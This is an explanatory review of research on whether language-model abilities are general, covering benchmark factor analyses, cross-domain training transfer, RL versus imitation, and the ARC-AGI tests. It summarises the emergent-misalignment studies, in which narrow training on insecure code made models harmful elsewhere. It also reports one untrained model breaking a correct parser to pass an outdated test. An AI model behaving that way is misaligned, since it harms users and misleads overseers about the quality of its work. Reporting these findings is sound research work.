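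The index's formula assumes that one number can describe each model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The formula still fits the scores well, and that fit, rather than the index's existence, is the evidence for a single ability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

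Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks without assuming a single capability. It used rank correlations, which depend only on how each benchmark orders the models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If maths and coding were unrelated abilities that developers improved independently, we would expect a much bigger gap. But we can't tell from the correlations why the abilities improved together, and some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

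### "Claudiness"

When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index, the first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and they were fairly similar for graduate-level science questions, coding and competition maths. This is what one would expect of a general factor.

The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual reasoning and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

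Epoch AI takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. In a strictly deep world, developers could only raise one underlying ability, so none could produce a model with a distinctive profile. Claudiness, if it is real, therefore rules out the strict version, but it is much weaker evidence about how far skills spread. Anthropic's work on coding might have made its models much better at maths, while OpenAI's work on maths helped its models even more.

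A larger dataset also has a second dimension, though not quite the same one. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and predicted them from the rest. Two factors worked better than one or three, giving predictions that were typically off by 4.6 percentage points. With a model's scores on only five benchmarks, they could predict the rest of its published results to within about four points.

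Four of the five models at one end of their second factor were again Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.1 generation. The benchmarks at that end tested coding and the handling of long texts. Agentic web searching was at the opposite end, with competition maths, whereas Epoch AI's analysis had put agentic tasks at Claude's end. The maths benchmarks included competitions held in 2026, so the factor may partly separate older benchmarks from newer ones. Both studies found that one number isn't quite enough, but they differ on what the second number measures.

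Benchmark scores also have some structure beyond two general factors. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) asked language models to guess how well AI systems would do on benchmarks. In one test, adding Claude Opus's guesses to a prediction based on two general factors cut the squared error by 42%. Part of what the two factors miss can therefore be predicted from knowledge of the systems and the benchmarks.

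### One factor, three factors or eight

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, reported one dominant factor across 591 models and 12 tests. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

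Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and again found several skill-like factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that there were eight and notes that the answer depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* also attributes the differing results to changes in which models are tested. A group that includes small, weak models will vary mostly in overall quality, while differences in particular strengths are easier to see among a few strong models.

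*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it, with a loading above 0.76. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released over the next six months. He thinks it fell because companies that had all been building larger models on more data began to specialise.

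That is plausible, but each period contained only seven models, and the benchmarks were becoming too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, their scores differ less, and chance errors account for more of the differences that remain. This lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. He concludes that models become better at one kind of task at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. If we subtract a student's average from her scores, the results above her average have to be balanced by results below it. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not models trade one skill for another. The pairs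 that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition maths correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlates with short programming problems, which suggests that there may be families of related skills.

### Two unrelated skills that improve together

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date can similarly create a correlation between language models' scores on unrelated skills. Suppose a developer has one team working on coding and another on image reading. The teams share nothing, and progress in one skill doesn't help the other, but both skills improve with every release. The table shows six releases at equal intervals. The "expected" columns give the values on the straight line that best fits each skill's scores over time.

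| Release | Coding score | Expected from date | Difference | Image score | Expected from date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 20 | +2 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 | −6 | 14 | 18 | −4 |
| 3 | 44 | 40 | +4 | 28 | 26 | +2 |
| 4 | 54 | 50 | +4 | 32 | 34 | −2 |
| 5 | 54 | 60 | −6 | 46 | 42 | +4 |
| 6 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 48 | 50 | −2 |

The coding and image scores correlate at 0.95, and a principal component analysis would find a "general factor" that explains 97% of the variance. But once we subtract the scores expected for each release date, the correlation is exactly zero. A release that was unusually good at coding for its date was no more likely to be unusually good at images. The first component's share of the variance also falls to 50%, the lowest possible value for two tests.

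Real benchmark scores don't behave like this. When Krakauer removed the time trend from his five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation remained positive. Zhu did a similar analysis with a larger set of recent models, using 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.) Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect reduced the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a 33-point drop.

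Models released at about the same time tend to be good or bad at everything together, so steady improvement over time can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out the contingent world, though. Companies offer expensive flagship models alongside small, cheap ones, and some companies are much richer than others, so separate spending on each skill could put one model ahead of its contemporaries in every skill.

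Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. If a single ability rose by the same amount with every release, the adjustment would remove that ability's effect and leave only noise. The correlations between scores would then vanish even though one ability had caused all the progress. Zhu makes the related point that the part of the scores that follows release date includes real improvement.

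Model size raises a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined 19 kinds of task and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. This factor partly reflected model size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Size is less clearly a distortion. If making a network larger improves its performance on everything, developers can raise many skills without working on each, which seems closer to the deep world. But size could instead help by letting a model learn more separate things from its data.

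### Other reasons why scores might agree

Developers train their models on much the same internet text and know which benchmarks other people will look at, both of which Krakauer mentions as differences from human testing. If the web contains a lot of good material on maths and biology but little on repairing looms, most models will be good at maths and biology and bad at repairing looms. Their strengths would reflect the data, even if learning maths did not help them with biology.

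Many of the models are also closely related, since one leaderboard can list several settings of the same model and several models from the same company. When Zhu kept only one entry for each underlying model, the general factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after removing release date grew from 15 points to 24. It is hard to put much weight on the exact percentage when a reasonable change in what counts as a separate model changes it this much.

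Missing scores are another problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had only 23% of the scores in a full table, and Ho and colleagues had 19%. The gaps aren't random, because popular models get tested on popular benchmarks and companies choose which results to publish. For its component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This is sensible for prediction, but it tends to make models look more consistent than they are. If a model scores like GPT-5 on the tests it has taken, the method fills in similar scores on the others, which may hide an unusual weakness.

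Researchers can avoid guessing missing scores by using only models with complete results, but this leaves far fewer models, and those may be unusual. It cut Zhu's sample from 421 configurations to 96.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. Many popular benchmarks consist of written questions with checkable answers, and a general factor extracted from them might reflect only that kind of work. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists regard it as a standard measure of people's ability to solve new problems. The models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average performance on the usual benchmarks.

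With at most ten models, that result is very imprecise, and the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7. The average over all three psychological tests also correlated strongly, at 0.86, with the standard benchmarks. But if the low figure for Raven's matrices holds up, a central test of human intelligence would be nearly unrelated to what the standard benchmarks measure in models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a similar difficulty for putting people on the same scale as models, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

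### What a general factor can tell us

The general factor is useful for prediction. In Zhu's study, a simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on benchmarks of paid professional work and agentic tasks. Three factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* found that, for 44 recently released systems, scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A company can use general scores to judge which of two models is likely to be better at an untested but fairly ordinary task.

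This also counts against an extreme version of the skill-by-skill view, in which a high score on one skill is no evidence of any other. But the predictions of a moderate version differ from those of the deep world only on tasks that no developer has worked on, and public benchmarks contain few of those.

Some models do well on a benchmark because their developers happened to train them on similar questions. To try to remove this advantage, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings from different benchmarks then became much more similar, and a single dimension described almost the whole table of scores.

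This is the best evidence for the deep side among the factor studies. It suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from what each model has practised, and that a model which learns well from practice in one field learns well in others. But the researchers had to train the models separately for each benchmark. A model could have a common ability to *learn* skills and still need separate training for each one, and developers who had to pay for that training would still be in something like a contingent world.

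The first component often accounts for more of the variance in models than the 40–60% typical of people, but that doesn't mean models are more general than people. The figure measures how consistently the test-takers differ from one another, so a mixed group of toddlers and professors would also produce a very large general factor. It can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, just as tests based on differences between people can miss abilities that everyone has. Models also differ from people in that companies design each new one to beat the last on a published list of tests.

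In both people and models, a general factor describes how individuals differ, not what would happen if one of them changed. Dev beats Ana on all four tests, but we can't tell from the table whether teaching Ana geometry would improve her vocabulary. To find out, we would have to teach her geometry and then test her vocabulary again.

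## Whether training in one field improves others

Developers may have made models broad by paying for one skill after another, but training in one skill could still improve others. Researchers can check this by training a model in one field and testing it in another, and they call any improvement transfer. Since 2025 they have run many such experiments, mostly on fairly small models with public weights. Transfer is common, but its size depends heavily on the fields and the model.

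### How a transfer experiment works

To find out whether training in field A helps in field B, a researcher needs three copies of the same model:

1. Test the first copy on B without any extra training.
2. Train the second copy on A, keep examples of B out of its training, and test it on B.
3. Train the third copy on B itself, with about the same amount of practice, and test it on B.

The third copy gives a sense of scale. A gain of five points from training on A is impressive if training on B gains six, but not if it gains fifty. The transfer ratio divides one gain by the other:

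transfer ratio = (B score after training on A − B score without training) / (B score after training on B − B score without training).

A ratio of 1 means training on A helped as much as training on B. A ratio of 0 means training on A didn't help, and a negative ratio means it did harm.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with all three copies in *Where and What to Reward?* They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy on 5,000 competition maths problems, and a program checked its final answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat prompts, and a separate network trained on people's preferences scored its replies.

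| Test | No extra training | Trained on the other field | Trained on the test's own field | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 0.93 |
| AIME (harder maths) | 7.7 | 11.7 | 14.3 | 0.61 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 |

On MATH500, for example, the ratio is (79.2 − 71.6) / (79.8 − 71.6) = 7.6 / 8.2, or 0.93, so practice at chatting improved the model's maths almost as much as maths practice did. Maths practice helped less with chat, although part of that gap comes from the scoring method. When Yin and colleagues scored the maths practice with the same preference-trained network, the AlpacaEval ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.53.

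After chat training, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Formatting errors had accounted for only 1.8%, so the gain did not come only from better presentation of answers. But the chat prompts covered many subjects and may have included some maths.

The ratio is unreliable when training in a field barely improves results in that field. On OlympiadBench, another maths test, maths practice added 2.6 points and chat practice added 4.9. The resulting ratio of 1.9 is not enough to conclude that chat practice is nearly twice as good as maths practice for learning maths.

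### Which fields help which

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
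| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Maths training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma became worse at planning and better at using tools. Maths training therefore does not consistently help with planning. Gemma is the weaker test, because its maths barely improved and so there was less improvement to carry over to other tasks.

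A third version trained on the same maths problems plus 5,000 coding problems. It scored 30.2 on CodeContests, so training on maths alone produced about 28% of the gain from training on both. On LiveCodeBench, another coding test, maths alone produced 81% of the gain. The coding problems also seem to have helped with maths. The mixed version scored 46.2 on AIME 2024, while the maths-only version scored 33.1 after the same number of training steps. Some of that difference could be noise from reinforcement learning, but the result is hard to explain if coding and maths are separate skills.

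Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain such mixed results with a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that worked on the practice problems more likely, and this preference carries over to new problems that resemble them. In the simplest case, where a valid strategy always succeeds, the chance of success on a new problem after training is

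P(valid and favoured) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities describe the model before training. "Favoured" strategies are those that training supports most strongly for this kind of problem.

Suppose a model uses exhaustive search on 20% of its attempts at a new problem, algebra on 30%, and comparison with a familiar example on 50%. If maths training eliminates the comparisons and leaves the ratio of search to algebra unchanged, the model's chance of solving a problem that requires search rises from 20% to 40% (0.2 / 0.5). Its chance of solving a problem that requires comparison falls from 50% to zero. So training can help in one field and hurt in another without teaching the model anything new. Real training is more complicated, but this explains why the same training could improve one model and worsen another that started with a different mix of methods.

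How much a field gains from training in others may depend on how much of it was in the model's pretraining data. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) built Guru, a collection of checkable problems in six fields, and trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time. The models readily improved at maths, coding and science after training in other fields. For logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables, improvement came mainly from training in the same field.

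Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining covers maths, coding and science so well that almost any reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model already has. They cite experiments in which Qwen's maths improved even when the rewards were random. So the improvement in the chat experiment may also not have come from anything the model learned about chatting. A fourth copy of the model, trained for the same time on something useless, would be a better control than an untrained one.

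Difficulty may also be part of the explanation. In the Guru experiments, training in other fields raised scores more on easy maths and coding tests than on hard ones, and barely raised them on the hardest. The chat experiment shows the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.93 on MATH500 and 0.61 on the harder AIME. Training on harder problems doesn't necessarily help in other fields. When the researchers trained a model only on harder maths, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher than after ordinary maths training, but its score on simple programming problems was 9.2 points lower.

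The most extreme result in the Guru study is on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields scored 39%, while three models of the same size that other groups had trained on maths or mostly scientific questions scored 1% or less. Scores this low are suspicious because the test gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn some. Perhaps those models could reason about the clues but failed to give an answer in the required form.

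Other studies also find that training in some fields transfers better than training in others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum levels of accuracy instead of ordinary test scores. Training on maths raised this minimum in every other field, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning, while training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered it by 4 points for maths. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes using such differences to plan training. While a model learns, the method estimates whether an adjustment that helps in one field would also help in the others, and gives more practice in the fields that help most widely. This could let developers improve several skills by training on one, at least among fields already in the training mix.

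### Learning by imitation and by reward

The training method affects transfer as much as the subject does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that were good at maths and found that many had not improved elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

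To check that the training method was responsible, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems using each method. Its score for following instructions was 69.2 before training, 70.0 after reinforcement learning, and 42.3 after imitating detailed solutions from a larger model. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues later found a similar contrast. Imitation raised their Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a maths test, from 14.3 to 63.0, far more than reinforcement learning did, but lowered its score on CodeContests, a programming test, from 21.0 to 11.9.

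The size of the benefit from reinforcement learning is less certain. Huan and colleagues use a "transferability index", which divides the average percentage improvement in other fields by that in maths. For other kinds of reasoning, the index was about 80%. Most of that comes from a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 on the planning test ACPBench. Ziheng Cheng's group measured a starting score of 54.3 for the same base model, which would lower the index to about 14%. A pretrained model can score very badly just because it doesn't answer in the expected form, so percentage improvements from a low start can make transfer look much larger than it is.

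### Working habits

Models may carry over ways of working, as well as subject knowledge, from one field to another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real code repositories, still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

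The trained model worked more carefully. It ran formal tests in 73% of its coding attempts, compared with 38% for the untrained model, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. It also strayed from its goal less often. In one coding task, the untrained model wrote a correct parser and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. In an office task, it noted that a student's timetable could not include a certain course, then chose that course anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

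Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they report a single training run. They did not train a copy of the model on software engineering, so there is no way to calculate a transfer ratio. Before the reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and could have picked up good habits from those. After training, it solved 77 coding tasks that it had previously failed, but judging by the overall scores, it also failed about 35 that it had solved before.

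*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, makes it more plausible that training on office work would improve performance in other fields. It found that agents transferred their skills better after training in environments that gave them a lot of information to process and required more complex planning. A task's complexity may therefore matter more than how realistic it looks. But the study also found that preliminary training of the kind Ritchie and colleagues used tends to weaken transfer to fields not covered in that training.

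Harmful behaviour can also spread from one field to others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), studied three models trained on narrow sets of harmful examples. The harmful behaviour spread readily to other subjects when the kind of task stayed the same, but much less when the kind of task changed.

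Dispositions spread more easily than skills. A model trained on much of the internet can already write both kind and cruel advice, so training only has to change which it chooses, and that one change can affect its answers on every subject. But solving a logic puzzle takes a series of correct steps, and changing a model's preferences won't teach it a step it can't do. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that skills spread as widely. Testing one's code is an intermediate case because it is a habit, but one that helps only a model that already knows how to write tests and fix the bugs they reveal.

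### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining put in, a model's breadth depends mostly on pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, defend this view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success is

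1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 99% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@N with a large N to look for abilities that a model has but rarely uses.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them with many. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities are "bounded by the base model". In their account, a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a stronger model's answers, but current reinforcement learning mostly makes it more likely to use patterns it already has.

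Later results are mixed. After maths training, the Qwen model in Ziheng Cheng's study solved 83% of AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, down from 90%, but 83% of AIME 2025 problems, up from 77%. Each exam has 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. The share solved rose from 34% to 51% on the BoxNet puzzle, which the untrained model rarely solved. Zhoujun Cheng's group also found that training widened the range of zebra puzzles their models could solve.

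With enough attempts, a model can also get problems right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would get 64% of the problems right at least once. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, 16 random guesses per question would get 99% right at least once. The untrained Qwen model's perfect score on GPQA after 1,024 attempts is therefore not evidence that it could reason its way to every answer.

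Tracking individual problems is more informative than comparing totals, because gains and losses can cancel out in a total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but losses of other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued. In the experiments of *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard reinforcement learning lost 6.3% of the problems the untrained model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

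The strategies models use change in a similar way. Ziheng Cheng's group collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model hadn't used on that question. These strategies may not be new to the model, because one that the untrained model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

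The line between new abilities and better use of old ones is less sharp than the debate suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the accumulation of errors, which Goldfeder and colleagues raised as an objection to language models. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 50 steps about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach before.

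*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' outputs but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. That is good evidence of sharpening, though only for arithmetic, which pretraining covers thoroughly. The Guru results suggest that models may have to learn more from reinforcement learning in fields that pretraining covers thinly. Most of these experiments also used small models and short training runs. Leading developers train for much longer, and Zhoujun Cheng's group mentions evidence that prolonged training can produce strategies that the original model doesn't use even in many attempts.

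### Generalising and copying during pretraining

Since so much depends on the starting model, it matters whether pretraining reliably produces abilities that generalise. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026), using questions on which copying a pattern and doing the task give different answers. In one test, a model sees three subtractions or additions whose correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the sequence gives 4, while doing the arithmetic gives 8.

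Wen and colleagues gave such tests to saved versions of four open models from different points in pretraining. OLMo3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 81% on the sequence test after 2.17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. It scored 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They call this "mode-hopping". They also found it in other tests, including one that reversed the labels on film reviews, so that a model had to call good reviews "negative" to follow the examples.

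The swings were probably not just noise in the tests, because the same models improved smoothly on ordinary benchmarks of maths, knowledge and text classification. The modes were also stable over short periods, since one more training step hardly changed a model's answers, even when the researchers made the step very large. Averaging the weights of five successive versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial methods compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determine which kind the model uses. By selecting the data, they could push one model steadily towards either copying or generalising, though they tried this on only one test.

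Larger models generalised more often, which is encouraging for people who expect language models to broaden. But there doesn't seem to be a single mechanism that makes a model general, since a model that generalised on one test often copied on another. The correlation between results from reversing the labels on film reviews and results from reversing them on business or science texts was below 0.1.

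The modes may also affect transfer after pretraining. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo3 on maths: one from 4.5 trillion tokens into pretraining, which had generalised well on their tests, and one from 4.9 trillion, which had done badly. The earlier version improved much more on GPQA and also did better than versions from the end of pretraining. They used imitation because reinforcement learning failed on these models, and they compared only a few versions, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, a failure to transfer could be due to when a developer stopped pretraining rather than a limit on language models in general.

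### A natural experiment

Developers of leading models rarely publish controlled experiments on transfer, but their releases sometimes resemble such experiments. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

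If we treat K3 as the untrained control and the 90.5% version as the one trained on hacking, the transfer ratio is (81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33), or about 0.83. Taken at face value, this ratio means that most of the improvement in hacking came from training on other things.

There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 but received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Some of those tasks may have taught skills very close to hacking, since a programmer who fixes a memory error and an attacker who exploits it both have to find it first. Removing the cyberattack material from later training also would not erase anything the base had learned about hacking in pretraining, and better coding skills could have made that knowledge more usable. The scores come from Moonshot, and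 it is unclear how thoroughly the company removed the material. The case is decent evidence that hacking is hard to separate from coding, but little evidence about transfer between distant fields.

Controlling a body looks much further from what language models learn. If a general-purpose language model could steer a simulated humanoid robot through a set of physical tasks without ever having practised anything similar, that would be impressive transfer. But outsiders seldom know all the tasks a developer used in training, which could include simulated robots. To calculate a transfer ratio, they would also need a version of the model trained specifically on the robot's tasks.

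The software between the model and the robot would also matter a great deal. Choosing from ready-made commands such as "walk forward" is mainly planning, which people often write about. It would be more surprising if the model could set the angle of every joint from moment to moment, because people do something similar with their own bodies but can hardly describe how.

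## Whether models can master unfamiliar tasks from little experience

One way to get around developers' secrecy about training is to invent tasks unlike anything a model is likely to have seen, give it no instructions, and measure how much practice it needs. The best-known such tests are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

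In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with practice or build it in. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skill. Roughly, and without the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

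Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it gains while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, and both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 8 units of experience and the other needs 198, their totals are 10 and 200, so the first is 20 times as intelligent by this measure.

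A high score therefore proves little if the system got it through practice on similar questions, because the experience in the denominator is large and the generalisation difficulty is close to zero. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

The formula oddly counts knowledge against a system. An employer would prefer an engineer who learns a new machine quickly because she has worked on fifty others, and wouldn't care that her learning was less impressive. But learning efficiency still matters for generality, since some tasks come up only once or twice.

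### How models overtook the first puzzles

Each puzzle in Chollet's original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but these scores came from 100 private ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, released a harder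 set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best models now score above 95% on that too.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, thinks developers have trained models on a huge number of puzzles like ARC's, whether deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and the developer can then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a new one might closely resemble some the model has already seen. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, though it doesn't show how much they contributed to the model's score.

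### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press at most five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

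The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the games depend only on ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. They also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

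The foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 for the released dataset.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

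### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h / a)².

The table shows this calculation for a level with a baseline of 20 actions. Each level is weighted by its number, so the fourth level of a five-level game is worth 4/15 of the total.

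| Actions the AI takes | h / a | Level score | Points towards the game's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 26.7 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 44% | 11.9 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% | 1.1 |

ARC Prize stops the AI after five times the median number of actions humans took, which is 100 actions here. An AI that beats the baseline on a level can earn a small bonus, which can make up for slower play on other levels. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula squares that figure, which gives 132%. An AI can't score above 100% on a game, and if it completes only three of five levels, it can get at most 40%.

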